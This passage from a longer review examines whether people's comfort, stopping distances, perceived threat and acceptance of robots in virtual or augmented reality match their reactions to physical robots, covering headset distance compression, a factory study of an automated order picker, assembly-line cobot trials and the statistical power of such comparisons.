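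The conflict may be smaller than it looks. People who control how close a robot comes can limit their discomfort by stopping it earlier, so they may be equally comfortable with two robots that stop at different distances. A researcher who wants to know which robot is more unpleasant would do better to have both stop at the same distance and then ask people how unpleasant each one is.

Herzog and colleagues conclude that results from the physical and augmented-reality robots are comparable in relative terms. In their experiment, people kept the largest virtual robot farther away than the smaller ones. Relative validity would require size to make the same difference with physical robots, but the experiment could not test this because its physical robot came in only one size.

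### Virtual objects look too near

People wearing a headset usually see objects as nearer than the software places them, an error called distance compression. This could explain the greater stopping distances, since people will say "stop" too early if the robot looks closer than it is.

Researchers measure compression by asking people how far away an object is, or by showing it to them and then having them walk to the spot without being able to see. *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* used both methods with 93 people, about a third in a real classroom and the rest in a virtual copy. The object was a red square on the floor, between 1 and 5 metres away. The table gives the average judgment as a share of the true distance.

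| | Real classroom | Quest | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken estimate | 94% | 82% | 75% |
| Walking without sight | 88% | 68% | 70% |

People also underestimated distances in the real classroom, so the headset's effect is the difference between the columns, not how far the headset figure falls below 100 per cent.

Headsets have improved, but not enough to remove the error. Kelly's meta-analysis, *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* (2023), reports evidence that people judge distance more accurately in modern headsets than in older ones. Yet judgments in the two Quest headsets averaged 74 per cent of the actual distance across both methods, close to the 73 per cent in a 2013 review of 33 studies. The Quest 2 has a sharper display than the Quest but did not produce significantly better judgments, so resolution is probably not the main problem. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics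 in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) lists other possible factors, including the headset's weight, its field of view and the size of the virtual room.

Compression can also occur in augmented reality. Some newer headsets, including the Quest 3 and the Apple Vision Pro, show the wearer's surroundings through cameras on the front. *How Video Passthrough Headsets Influence Perception of Self and Others* (2024) cites reports of people underestimating distances in these two headsets, and a throwing experiment in which people underestimated distances more when they saw the room through cameras than with no headset. Compression could therefore affect how people see the floor and the furniture as well as the robot.

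The amount of compression varies so much between experiments that no standard correction exists. Even for a single headset, the HTC Vive, studies have reported average judgments from 66 to 102 per cent of the true distance. Kitamoto and Yamada (2026), in *Distance Perception and Spatial Impression in Immersive Virtual Spaces*, found a fairly small effect even with an older Oculus Rift. In their experiment, 53 architecture students sat at a table and estimated the distance to a dummy 2.45 metres away. The average estimate was 2.48 metres in the real room and 2.27 metres in the headset, about 8 per cent less.

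### From compression to a stopping distance

Suppose a virtual robot 1.5 metres away looks as if it is 1.3 metres away, and that the error is proportional, so everything in the headset looks 1.3/1.5, or about 87 per cent, as far away as it is. A person who becomes uncomfortable when a robot seems closer than 1.2 metres will stop a physical robot at 1.2 metres, assuming they see real distances correctly. In the headset, they will stop the robot when

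0.867 × virtual distance = 1.2 metres,

which gives a virtual distance of 1.38 metres. The person's idea of what is too close has not changed at all, but the recorded distance has grown by 18 cm. If the error were a fixed 20 cm instead of a proportion, the answer would be 1.40 metres, so the assumption matters little at this range.

The same calculation works when people also misjudge real distances. The virtual stopping distance is the real one multiplied by the ratio of the real judgment to the virtual judgment. For spoken estimates in the Quest, that is 1.2 × 94/82, which again gives 1.38 metres. The next table applies this calculation to each measurement above.

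| Measurement of compression | Predicted stop for a person who stops a physical robot at 1.2 m |
|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, spoken estimate | 1.31 m |
| Quest, spoken estimate | 1.38 m |
| Quest 2, spoken estimate | 1.50 m |
| Quest 2, walking without sight | 1.51 m |
| Quest, walking without sight | 1.55 m |

The predicted shift ranges from 11 to 35 cm, and part of that range comes from the measurement method rather than the headset. It isn't clear whether people feel that a robot is too close based on the kind of distance judgment they express in words or the kind they use when walking.

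These predictions are probably a little high for a robot that stops nearby. They use averages over distances of up to 5 metres, and in the Quest experiment the gap between real and virtual walking judgments grew with distance. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics* also describes larger errors beyond a person's immediate surroundings.

### Whether discomfort adds to the shift

People tend to underestimate virtual distances, and this compression is large enough by itself to noticeably shift how close they let a robot come. Herzog and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Participants made larger errors in estimating distance with the augmented-reality robot than with the physical one, and they kept the augmented-reality robot farther away without reporting more discomfort. If most of the errors were underestimates, compression alone may explain the extra distance.

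Li and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that people kept the virtual robot farther away because they found it more discomforting. But compression could cause the discomfort. A robot that looks 20 cm closer than it should is likely to feel more unpleasant, so a higher discomfort score does not show that the simulation gets anything wrong besides distance.

There is some evidence that the two can differ. Kitamoto and Yamada's students also rated how open the space felt, from 1 (oppressive) to 5 (open), with the dummy at several angles.

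| Position of the dummy | Judged distance, room | Judged distance, headset | Openness, room | Openness, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 2.66 m | 2.46 m | 2.91 | 2.19 |
| Directly to the side | 2.23 m | 1.96 m | 4.04 | 4.02 |

Compression was slightly stronger when the dummy was to the side, but the headset made the space feel more oppressive only when the dummy was in front or at a moderate angle. Kitamoto and Yamada also found that distance estimates and openness ratings were unrelated, and concluded that compression is not the only source of the oppressive feeling. But a seated dummy is a poor substitute for an approaching robot, and people may find a space oppressive without being uncomfortable with what is in it.

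Ogi and colleagues' second experiment supports the same conclusion. It added a 180 cm robot, as tall as the virtual human, and a human character of the same height with a different face. People kept significantly farther from the tall robot than from the short one. The distance they kept from the new human character differed significantly from the distance they kept from the real experimenter, while the distance for the first virtual human did not. All the virtual characters appeared in the same headset, so differences between them can't come from the equipment alone. But with only nine students, the contrast between the two human characters could easily be chance.

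Familiarity with the setting made little difference to how close people let the robot come in Li and colleagues' experiment, which also slightly weakens the case that compression is the only explanation. *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* cites studies in which people judged distances better when the headset showed a replica of the room they were standing in. If Li's familiar setting was close enough to such a replica, it should have reduced compression, and people should have let the robot come nearer.

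A stop-distance experiment could easily test this directly by also asking people, when they say "stop", how far away the robot looks. If compression is the whole explanation, the physical and virtual robots should look equally far away at that moment, even though their actual distances differ. Suppose the person in the example stops the virtual robot at 1.60 metres. It looks 1.39 metres away, still farther than the person's limit of 1.2 metres. Compression accounts for 18 cm of the 40 cm shift, and the other 22 cm must come from something else, such as dislike of the virtual robot.

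Even this test assumes that people have one fixed limit. *Beyond boundaries* (Bretin, 2025) reports five headset studies of how people keep their distance from drones, and finds that several motives affect that distance, including self-protection, social appropriateness and getting on with a task. These motives can conflict, as when someone wants both to approach a drone and to stay away from it. A headset could change how much each motive matters relative to the others, for instance by making self-protection less important. People would then stop the machine at a different distance even if they saw it perfectly.

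Compression probably explains much of the shift, and discomfort probably adds an amount that depends on the robot's appearance. None of these experiments measured the two effects separately.

### Experiments that found similar behaviour

Other researchers have reported that people respond to physical and virtual robots in much the same way. They did not ask anyone to stop an approaching robot, which may be why their results look so different.

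In *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023), a robot guided people around a small art gallery with five paintings. The robot, Temi, has wheels and a touchscreen but no arms. Ten people took the tour in a physical room, ten in an HTC Vive headset, and ten on a 30-inch screen with a gamepad. The researchers recorded how far people stayed from the robot and treated this as a sign of trust.

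On the walk to the first painting, people followed the physical robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres, the headset robot at 0.98 metres and the screen robot at 1.98 metres. After that, the differences shrank. The table shows how much farther from the robot people stayed in the two simulations than in the physical room. A minus sign means they stayed closer.

| | Headset | Screen |
|---|---|---|
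| Walk to the first painting | 24 cm | 124 cm |
| First painting | 11 cm | 87 cm |
| Second painting | −8 cm | 50 cm |
| Third painting | 6 cm | 30 cm |
| Fourth painting | 5 cm | 28 cm |
| Fifth painting | 1 cm | 12 cm |

Plomin and colleagues wanted to know whether the headset matched reality, so they counted any p-value below .20 as significant to make a difference easier to detect. By that standard, people kept farther from the robot in the headset than from the real one on the first walk (p = .057), but not at any of the paintings. The researchers conclude that a single early measurement would have supported Li's finding, and that only repeated measurements showed the distances converging. Trust and engagement scores did not differ significantly.

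Compression could explain the gap in the first walk. For the gap to be 0.98 metres instead of 0.74, people would have to see virtual distances as about 76 per cent of their real size. That figure is well within the range reported in studies of the HTC Vive, but the range also includes almost no compression.

The match at the paintings is less precise than it looks in the last row. With ten people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference at the fifth painting runs from 22 cm closer in the headset to 24 cm farther away, so the true gap could be as large as the one on the first walk.

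Factors other than comfort also affected where people stood. They had to get close enough to touch the robot's display, with a real or virtual hand, and they presumably wanted a good view of the painting. Plomin and colleagues acknowledge that the paintings may have had a best viewing spot, and suggest repeating the tour without the robot. If people would have stood in roughly the same place without it, similar distances are weak evidence of how close they would let a robot come.

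In an earlier experiment described by Plomin and colleagues, Kamide and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference between the distances people kept from a real humanoid and a virtual one, but people reported different feelings about the two. Similar distances therefore don't prove that people have similar opinions of a real robot and a virtual one.

In *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction*, Arunachalam, Singamaneni and Alami (2026) had 21 people meet a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in an arena fitted with motion-capture cameras and in a virtual copy of it. In one task the robot crossed the person's path at a right angle, and in the other they passed each other. Participants rated how socially aware the robot seemed and how comfortable the encounter was, and the researchers tracked how participants walked and where they turned their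 heads.

People judged the robot's social awareness similarly in both settings, and their movements were also consistent. But an ordinary test with 21 participants could easily miss a modest shift, even with the same people in both settings. It has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if the average change is at least about 0.65 times the standard deviation of the individual changes.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the stop-distance studies. A robot designed to be considerate presumably leaves people plenty of room. If it passes 2 metres away and the headset makes that look like 1.7 metres, both distances may be comfortable for someone whose limit is 1.2 metres. Compression would matter if the robot passed at 1.3 metres, which is fine in reality but looks too close in the headset. Stop-distance experiments test people at their limit, so they are more sensitive to compression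 than ratings of a well-behaved robot. An engineer who wants to know how narrow a pass people will tolerate needs a stop-distance experiment.

One pilot study found that people stayed closer to a virtual robot than to a physical one. In *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People*, Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues (2020) told people facing a Pepper robot to keep their starting distance of 1.5 metres as it rolled slowly backwards and forwards. They averaged 1.39 metres from the physical robot and 1.03 metres from the virtual one.

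Compression can't easily explain this. Even if the starting distance looked too short in the headset, people could have ended up in the right place by keeping it looking the same. Grzeskowiak and colleagues suggest that people were less afraid of colliding with the virtual robot. But they had usable data from only five people, and errors in the robot's motion sensors made it appear to move faster in the headset. Some participants also heard the physical robot driving elsewhere in the room and used the sound to time their steps.

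If the fear explanation is right, a headset has two opposite effects. It makes the robot look nearer, which leads people to back away, but they also tolerate the robot closer because it cannot hit them. The second effect might be stronger for a more dangerous machine, such as the large automated vehicles that factory workers have judged in simulation.

### Getting used to a virtual robot

The convergence in Plomin and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few minutes of practice might bring people's behaviour in simulation closer to their behaviour in reality. The evidence is much stronger for the screen than for the headset. On the screen, the distance people kept from the robot fell significantly, by 46 cm, between the first and fourth paintings. In the headset, most of the convergence happened between the first walk and the first painting, when people stopped following a moving robot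 and stood next to a stationary one. People may keep different distances when walking and when standing, which could explain this change without any effect of practice.

People using the screen were probably learning how to use the equipment. Six of the ten had never used a gamepad, and on the first walk they stayed an average of 2.24 metres from the robot, compared with 1.58 metres for the others. Two people said they had stayed back to fit both the robot and the painting on the screen. They may have moved closer once they knew that the robot always stopped on their right. People could have moved closer for these reasons without becoming more comfortable with the robot itself.

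*Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* cites several studies in which people wearing a headset judged distances more accurately after practice walking around a virtual scene. Ordinary exploring was as effective as a controlled exercise. The improvement was greater for distance judgments made by walking than for judgments of size. Giving people a virtual body also helped. In a stop-distance experiment, people stand still while the robot moves, so they get little of this practice unless they explore the scene first.

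The correction can persist after people take off the headset, making them misjudge real distances. When the same people judge both robots, those who have adapted to the headset may then stop the physical robot at a distance they would not otherwise have chosen, while those who start with the physical robot have no comparable adaptation to carry over. Herzog and colleagues balanced the order of their trials, but that would not fully remove an effect that occurs in only one order.

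People might also let a robot come closer as they get used to the robot itself, for example after it has approached ten times without incident. This would not harm the comparison if it happened equally fast in both settings. In a headset, however, people may also learn that the robot can pass straight through them. Plomin and colleagues note that their virtual robot could do this, and that knowing it may have affected the distances people chose, even though nobody tried it. Practice also does not always make a simulation more lifelike, since visitors to the virtual pit reported less presence as well as less fear on later visits. People who at first keep a virtual robot too far away could eventually let it come closer than they would in reality.

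Plomin and colleagues gave people roughly two minutes of training and recommend longer sessions, especially with a gamepad. The training took place in an empty virtual room, so people could practise moving but had no robot to judge. To find out how much practice is enough, researchers would need to repeat stop-distance trials with both a physical and a virtual robot until the distances stabilise in each.

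## Factory workers judging a large automated vehicle

In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) found that ten factory workers tended to feel more threatened by a virtual automated order picker than by the physical one. An order picker is a truck that carries pallets around a warehouse while workers load goods onto them. The workers stood still while the truck drove around them, both in reality and in a headset. If people tolerate a virtual machine because they know it cannot hit them, the workers should have felt less threatened by the virtual truck, especially since the physical one could seriously injure them.

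Experiments with machines like this are rare. *A Literature Review on Safety Perception and Trust during Human–Robot Interaction* (Haney and Liang, 2024) found 50 studies of mobile robots relevant to industry. Only two used commercially available industrial robots, and almost all 50 took place in laboratories.

### Three paths around a standing worker

The workers assembled trucks or drove forklifts in Hamburg for STILL, the company that makes the order picker. Nine were men, half were 50 or older, and four had significant experience with automated vehicles. The order picker was a research version of STILL's OPX iGo neo. STILL's product page *Automated order pickers* lists load capacities of 2,000 kg for the OPX 20 and 2,500 kg for the OPX 25.

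The truck drove straight towards the worker at up to 1.6 metres per second, slowed to 0.8, flashed an amber light and swerved. After passing the worker, it returned to its original line and sped up. It kept the smallest safety distances allowed on the aggressive path, generous clearance on the calm path, and a distance in between on the medium path. The virtual truck behaved much the same way and made realistic driving noises.

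### Measuring threat from moment to moment

A rating given after the truck has passed doesn't show when the worker felt threatened. Howey and colleagues therefore gave the workers a controller with a pressure-sensitive trigger and asked them to press harder the more threatened they felt. The reading T ran from 0 (relaxed) to 1 (fully pressed). The researchers plotted it against s, the distance the truck had travelled, and calculated the area under the curve:

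area = ∫ T(s) ds,

taken from the start to the end of the stretch they analysed. T has no units, so if s is in metres, the area is too. A worker who presses the trigger halfway while the truck travels 4 metres, and then fully for another 1.5 metres, produces an area of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5.

The area combines how strongly people react with how long they react, so a short fright and a long, mild unease can produce the same area. It also depends on the truck's speed: one second of pressing adds twice as much area at 1.6 metres per second as at 0.8, and pressing while the truck is stopped beside a worker adds none, however frightened the worker is. Howey and colleagues also recorded how long the workers pressed the trigger, which avoids this problem.

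Continuous measures can pick up discomfort that observers miss. In *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions*, Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn gave 28 people a handheld slider running from a happy face to a sad face. Two people used it to report discomfort when a robot moved behind them, but showed no other sign of discomfort on video. In *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies* (2006), by Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues, seven people recorded 58 uncomfortable states with their sliders. Two researchers watching the video both noticed discomfort in only 31 per cent of those states.

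However, most of the 28 people forgot about the slider after the first task, and one moved it by accident while opening a pen. *Feeling-of-safety slider* describes a field study with approaching vehicles in which 71 per cent of participants said they could use such a device naturally. A trigger has a similar weakness, because a worker who forgets it produces the same zero as one who feels safe. This would distort the comparison between the physical and virtual trucks if workers forgot more often with one than with the other.

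### More threat in the headset

| Path | Truck | Trials with any press | Mean area | Mean time pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Physical | 75% | 2.0 | 3.8 s |
| Aggressive | Virtual | 90% | 3.5 | 6.4 s |
| Medium | Physical | 50% | 0.7 | 1.1 s |
| Medium | Virtual | 40% | 0.6 | 1.8 s |
| Calm | Physical | 20% | 0.7 | 0.9 s |
| Calm | Virtual | 30% | 0.9 | 2.4 s |

On the aggressive path, the mean area was 75 per cent larger in the headset and the mean pressing time was 67 per cent longer. These increases are similar, so the workers seem to have pressed for longer in the headset rather than much harder. They reacted most to the physical truck as it began to swerve, but reacted to the virtual truck throughout the encounter.

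After each run, the workers also rated the path from 1 (much too unsafe) to 5 (much safer than necessary). They gave the aggressive path a 1 or 2 in the headset and mostly a 2 in reality. The median rating for the calm path was 3 in the headset and 4 in reality. Across all three paths, ratings averaged 0.7 points lower in the headset.

Howey and colleagues asked the workers to compare the virtual truck directly with the real one. On average, the workers said the virtual truck felt less safe, closer and slightly faster. Distance compression would make the truck look closer. Three workers said they felt less safe in the headset even though they always knew they were in no real danger.

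Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, expected the opposite effect. They had 56 people load boxes onto a virtual robot in a Cave, and average fear ratings never rose above 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. They suggest that fear was low because people knew the robot could not hurt them. But they had no physical robot for comparison, and people may not be very frightened of a slow robot that is helping them. Howey's workers also knew that the virtual truck could not hurt them, yet they did not feel safer in the headset than in reality. Knowing this may still have reduced their fear, but the truck's apparent closeness and speed may have increased it by more.

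The order of the trials could also have contributed. Howey and colleagues do not report whether the workers met the physical or the virtual truck first. If most met the virtual truck first, they may have been more nervous around it simply because the situation was new.

The difference in trigger area between the headset and the physical truck was largest on the aggressive path, while the difference in median ratings was largest on the calm one. The limits of the two scales may explain this. A worker who feels no threat from the physical truck is already not pressing the trigger, so it cannot register changes in how safe the worker feels within that comfortable range. Similarly, a worker who already rates the aggressive path 1 or 2 has little room to rate it lower.

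This makes relative validity hard to judge. The mean area was smaller for the calm path than for the aggressive one, by 1.3 in reality and 2.6 in the headset. By this measure the headset doubled the difference between the paths, but it did not exaggerate the difference in ratings.

### The order of the three paths

In both settings, all three trigger measures were lower for the calm path than for the aggressive one, which Howey and colleagues describe as consistent with people feeling less threatened as the clearance grew. But the medium path did not always fall between the two. In reality, the mean area was the same for medium and calm. In the headset, both the area and the pressing time were higher for calm than for medium, even though the truck left more room on the calm path.

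The share of trials in which workers pressed the trigger did fall steadily in both settings, so the few who pressed on the calm path must have pressed a lot. If the mean areas include trials with no press, dividing each mean by the share of trials with a press gives the average area for those trials. This was about 1.4 for the medium path and 3.5 for the calm one in physical reality, and about 1.5 and 3.0 in the headset.

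A few nervous workers could produce this pattern. With ten trials per path, one person fully pressing the trigger for an extra 3 metres on the virtual calm path would account for the whole difference in mean area between medium and calm. The trigger data show that the aggressive path was the most threatening in both settings, but not which of the other two paths people preferred.

### What ten workers can show

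Howey and colleagues describe their findings as indicative and report no significance tests, but their published averages allow a rough check. For the aggressive path, the standard deviation of the area was 3.3 in the headset and 2.0 in reality. With ten people tested in both, the difference of 1.5 between the means would be significant at the .05 level only if the workers' areas in the two settings were correlated at about 0.8 or higher. If the correlation were 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.6 lower in the headset to 3.6 higher. The trigger data are therefore compatible with either a large increase in threat in the headset or no increase.

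On the same assumption about correlations, the aggressive path differs clearly from the other two in the headset (p = .01 to .02) and less clearly in reality (p = .04 to .07). These p-values are rough, because many trials had an area of zero and the test works best with normally distributed data. The number of trials is also uncertain, because ten people with one run each could not have pressed the trigger in exactly 75 per cent of trials. Some runs must have been missing or repeated.

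The workers' ratings after each run and their answers to the direct comparison agreed with the trigger data from the aggressive path. All three measures came from the same ten people, so they aren't independent, but their agreement makes it more likely that the headset increased the sense of threat and less likely that a fault in the trigger data explains the result.

Ten people are also too few to show that the settings match, since only a large shift would be likely to be statistically significant. In interviews, seven workers said the results would transfer well, one expected some differences, and two thought a comparison would be difficult. Their opinions are useful, but someone can find two encounters similar and still rate them differently.

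Testing the same workers in both settings could have shown whether each person ranked the paths the same way in both, but Howey and colleagues report only group results. All the workers also stood still, so the experiment cannot show how they would judge the truck while walking or carrying something.

### Transferring a ranking or a threshold

Suppose a factory will use a path only if its median rating is at least 4. The calm path would pass in reality, with a median of 4, but fail in the headset, with a median of 3. The aggressive path ranks last in both, so an engineer could still use the headset to decide which path to drop.

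An offset changes a decision only when the threshold falls between a path's simulated and real ratings. If the factory required only a 3, the calm path would pass in both settings and the aggressive path would fail in both. If the headset lowers every rating by 0.7 and the threshold is 4, the factory will wrongly reject any path whose real rating is at least 4 but below 4.7. Simulated ratings can therefore lead to the right decision on very good and very bad paths but the wrong one on paths near the threshold, where engineers are most likely to need help.

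The same problem can occur with the trigger. If a factory required that workers press it in no more than a quarter of passes, the calm path would meet the requirement in reality (20 per cent) but not in the headset (30 per cent). With ten trials in each setting, though, that difference would be a single press.

The wording of the rating scale complicates the choice of threshold. Since 5 means "much safer than necessary", a 3, the middle of the scale, presumably means the path is about right. On that reading, workers found the calm path about right in the headset but more cautious than necessary in reality. An engineer aiming for a 3 would accept that path from the headset results, and the physical truck would then take a wider detour than workers needed.

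Whether the factory aims for a 3 or a 4, relying on the headset makes it too cautious, which wastes time and floor space but does not frighten anyone. If workers had felt safer in the headset, as Haney and colleagues expected, engineers would approve paths that workers found threatening in reality. Haney and colleagues recommend using their results to compare conditions rather than to set absolute levels of safety, which is sensible whichever way the error goes.

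If the engineer added 0.7 to every headset rating to correct the error, the calm path's median would rise only to 3.7, still below 4, because the gap on that path was a full point. An accurate correction would require the engineer to test similar paths with a physical truck and enough people to estimate the gap accurately.

### Paths the workers designed themselves

Howey and colleagues also asked the workers to design their own paths in the headset. The workers moved virtual copies of the truck to set where it would swerve, how far it would move sideways and where it would return. They could see the path on the virtual floor and test it as often as they liked. They generally chose a sideways distance similar to the medium path's, but wanted the truck to start swerving early, as on the calm path. They preferred it to pass 1.5 to 2 metres away.

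This distance runs from the person to the centre of the truck, so the gap between the worker and the truck's side was smaller. A safety rule requiring 1.5 to 2 metres of free space would therefore leave workers more room than they had asked for.

The workers tried their own paths only in the headset, so that the limits of a physical test would not restrict their choices. Nobody checked whether they would choose the same distances beside a physical truck. They might well accept shorter ones. If virtual distances looked 13 per cent too short, as in the earlier example of a stopping distance, 1.5 to 2 metres in the headset would correspond to about 1.3 to 1.7 metres in reality. To test this, the same workers could rate the physical truck as it drove the chosen paths, wherever safety rules allowed, along with slightly narrower and wider versions.

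## Acceptability and trust when working with robots

The factory workers in Hamburg stood still for a few seconds while a truck drove past, but people who share an assembly line with a robot work beside it for whole shifts. They have to decide whether they accept it working next to them and whether they trust it to do its part of the job. Researchers comparing these judgments in simulation and in reality have mostly found no significant difference in questionnaire scores. People's bodily reactions, working pace and tactics have matched less well, and some of the experiments were too small for similar scores to be strong evidence that the judgments transfer.

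### A robot beside car workers

Weistroffer and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Acceptability of Human-Robot Co-Presence on Assembly Lines*, had car-industry operators work beside a physical robot and beside a virtual one. Dallas and colleagues describe the virtual version as a Cave, the kind of projection room Slater and colleagues used for their obedience experiment.

*New Challenges for Human-Robot Collaboration in an Industrial Context* (Coupeté, Weistroffer and colleagues, 2016) describes a task taken from real car plants. A robot stuck a sealing sheet to a car door by running a small wheel along its edge, a task that can injure the wrists of the people who do it now. The operator did other work next to the robot, which stood either close by or farther away. Operators completed four cycles of four doors at each distance. The researchers took bodily measurements after each cycle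 and, after each distance, asked about usability, safety, the robot's skills, the operator's general impression and acceptability.

Operators preferred the layout with the robot farther away, and found it safer, more usable and more acceptable. The trend was the same with the physical and virtual robots, so a manager choosing between the two layouts could have relied on the virtual version. This is a fairly easy test, though, because there were only two layouts and most people would guess that workers prefer the distant robot.

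It is less clear whether the ratings were equally high in both settings. Weistroffer and colleagues found no significant difference in questionnaire results between the two settings. Coupeté and colleagues reported that operators accepted the virtual robot more than the real one and felt less constrained by it. Both can be true if the difference was too small to reach significance.

If operators really did accept the virtual robot more, the error is the opposite of the one in Hamburg, where workers found the virtual truck more threatening. It is also more dangerous, because a company could approve a robot in the Cave that its workers would reject on the line. The difference may come from the machines, as the truck drove straight at people before swerving, while the assembly-line robot worked on a door. The display could also matter, because people in a Cave can see their own bodies, and the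 volunteers who loaded boxes onto a virtual robot in Haney and colleagues' Cave also reported little fear.

Bodily reactions differed more clearly between the virtual and physical versions. Skin conductance rose after operators worked close to the robot, but the increase in bodily measures was significant only in the physical version. Weistroffer and colleagues conclude that virtual reality is good enough for preliminary questionnaires about acceptability, but a complete study still needs a physical robot. Coupeté and colleagues think people are less sensitive to stress in a virtual environment. That fits the gym-ball experiment, in which drivers' heart rates rose in the real car but not in the simulator.

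But a rise can be significant in one setting and not in the other without the two rises differing significantly from each other, as with the professional drivers' reasons for their ratings. People also sweat from effort, not only from fear. The operators felt they were making less physical effort in the Cave, and according to Dallas and colleagues they completed more tasks in the physical version, so some of the extra skin conductance may have come from harder work. Effort alone would explain why it rose after working close to the robot only if the close layout was also more tiring. It may have been, since operators said that working close to the robot imposed more constraints and forced them to adapt to it.

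Coupeté and colleagues also describe a second task, in which a robot gave operators the parts of a motor hose. The robot either put the parts on a table, handed them over directly, or held the main part while the operator screwed the others on. Operators either pressed a button for each robot action or worked with a robot that seemed to respond by itself, though a person was secretly pressing the buttons. They preferred the robot that seemed to respond by itself, and the physical and virtual results correlated well. A constant offset between the two sets of results would not change the correlation, so this again supports using virtual reality to compare designs, but it is little evidence of whether workers would accept the design they prefer.

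### A hundred people and a virtual twin

In 2026, researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, published a much larger comparison. In it, 61 people played a collaborative game with a physical cobot, a robot built to work close to people, while 39 others played it with the robot's virtual twin in virtual reality. The game, the procedure and the robot's behaviour were the same in both. The researchers preregistered the comparison, committing to a plan in advance so that they could not later pick whichever measures gave the neatest results.

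Self-reports on matters such as attitudes to the robot, trust and presence did not differ significantly between the physical and virtual versions. People took longer over the tasks with the physical robot, perhaps because they were more careful around it or because real objects take longer to handle than virtual ones. The virtual version cost substantially less to run, which is the main reason to use it.

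This is better evidence of a match than most of the experiments described so far, but it isn't proof that people judged the two robots equally. A test's power is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size. Power depends on how much the difference between two group averages would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment many times. For groups of 61 and 39, that variation (the standard error) is

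√(1/61 + 1/39) = 0.205 standard deviations of the ratings.

To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 times as large as the standard error, or about 0.40 standard deviations. If the true difference were exactly 0.40, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing it, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

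(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.205 = 0.57 standard deviations.

The same reasoning gives the chance of detecting other differences.

| True difference between the settings | Chance that the test finds it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 16% |
| 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.57 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 97% |

A difference of 0.57 standard deviations would greatly affect acceptability. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and 80 per cent of people rate a virtual robot highly enough to accept it. If everyone rated the physical robot 0.57 standard deviations lower, only about 61 per cent would accept it. An experiment of this size would fail to detect such a drop one time in five.

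The researchers found no significant difference in any of the several self-reports they compared, so a large general shift is unlikely. They could easily have missed a moderate shift in one of them, such as trust. The groups of 61 and 39 also came from two separate studies, so they may have differed in more than the robot they met.

### Testing for equality

An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin. Equivalence is usually tested with two one-sided tests, one checking whether the data rule out simulated ratings that are too high by the margin or more, and the other checking the same for ratings that are too low. If both succeed, the researcher can conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90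 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin.

In an equivalence test, a small, noisy experiment produces a confidence interval too wide to fit within the required margin. Recruiting too few people therefore can't lead researchers to conclude that simulation and reality match, as it can with an ordinary significance test.

The hard part of an equivalence test is choosing the margin, the largest difference that would still be unimportant. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) decided against such a test in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* because they knew of no sound way to choose a margin for perceived safety or workload. Research on robots lacks the conventions that clinical trials have for choosing one.

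One way to set the margin for an equivalence test is to start from the decision that depends on the ratings. Suppose a company could tolerate a fall in acceptance from 80 per cent in simulation to 70 per cent in reality, but no more. On a bell curve, that fall corresponds to a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, which can serve as the margin. The Linz researchers report no significant differences, but their groups of 61 and 39 were too small for any equivalence test to confirm a match this close. With groups of that size, the 90 per cent interval extends 0.34 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so it would not fit inside the margin even if the two groups' averages were identical. They would have needed about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a match that really existed.

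Hümmer and colleagues had 29 people build simple structures from blocks alongside a robot. Some worked at a laboratory bench, and the others worked in a web browser, dragging the blocks with a mouse. In a pilot study, dragging was faster than picking up real blocks, so the researchers added a traffic light that signaled when participants could take the next block. They adjusted its timing so that people worked at the same speed relative to the robot in both versions.

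None of the six questions about safety produced a significant difference, though "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" came closest (p = .07). With groups this small, an ordinary test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of significant differences does not prove equality, but they consider 29 people sufficient because laboratory studies of this kind typically have about that many. That is a poor reason, since typical studies may also be too small.

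The laboratory group also had reasons to feel safe which may not apply to future factory workers. Its members had touched the robot and moved it by hand before they started, and 40 per cent had already worked with robots. People felt quite safe on average in both versions, so a difference between the versions would be hard to detect. One question was whether people were comfortable that the robot would not hurt them, and those who saw it in a web browser could answer yes however it behaved, because it could not reach them.

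Hümmer and colleagues cared more about the order in which people placed the blocks. In one task, people finished the front structure first, finished the back one first, or alternated between the two. People used all three strategies in both versions, but 6 of the 16 in the browser alternated, compared with 2 of the 13 in the laboratory. Chance could easily produce that gap. The researchers accept that the strategies matched, partly because they think people are unlikely to behave differently without a measurable difference in how safe they feel or how hard they find the work. That reasoning relies heavily on questionnaires that could have detected only very large differences.

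### Effects that shrink in person

All these comparisons test whether people rate the same robot the same way in two settings. But an engineer choosing between two designs needs to know whether changing the robot affects people the same way in both settings. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, found two such effects online but could not reproduce either with a physical robot.

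The researchers studied mind perception, or how far people think a robot can, for example, feel pain or have goals. They changed the robot, a small humanoid called NAO, and measured how much this affected the ratings. This makes the study useful here, although mind perception is not a judgment of risk, comfort or acceptability.

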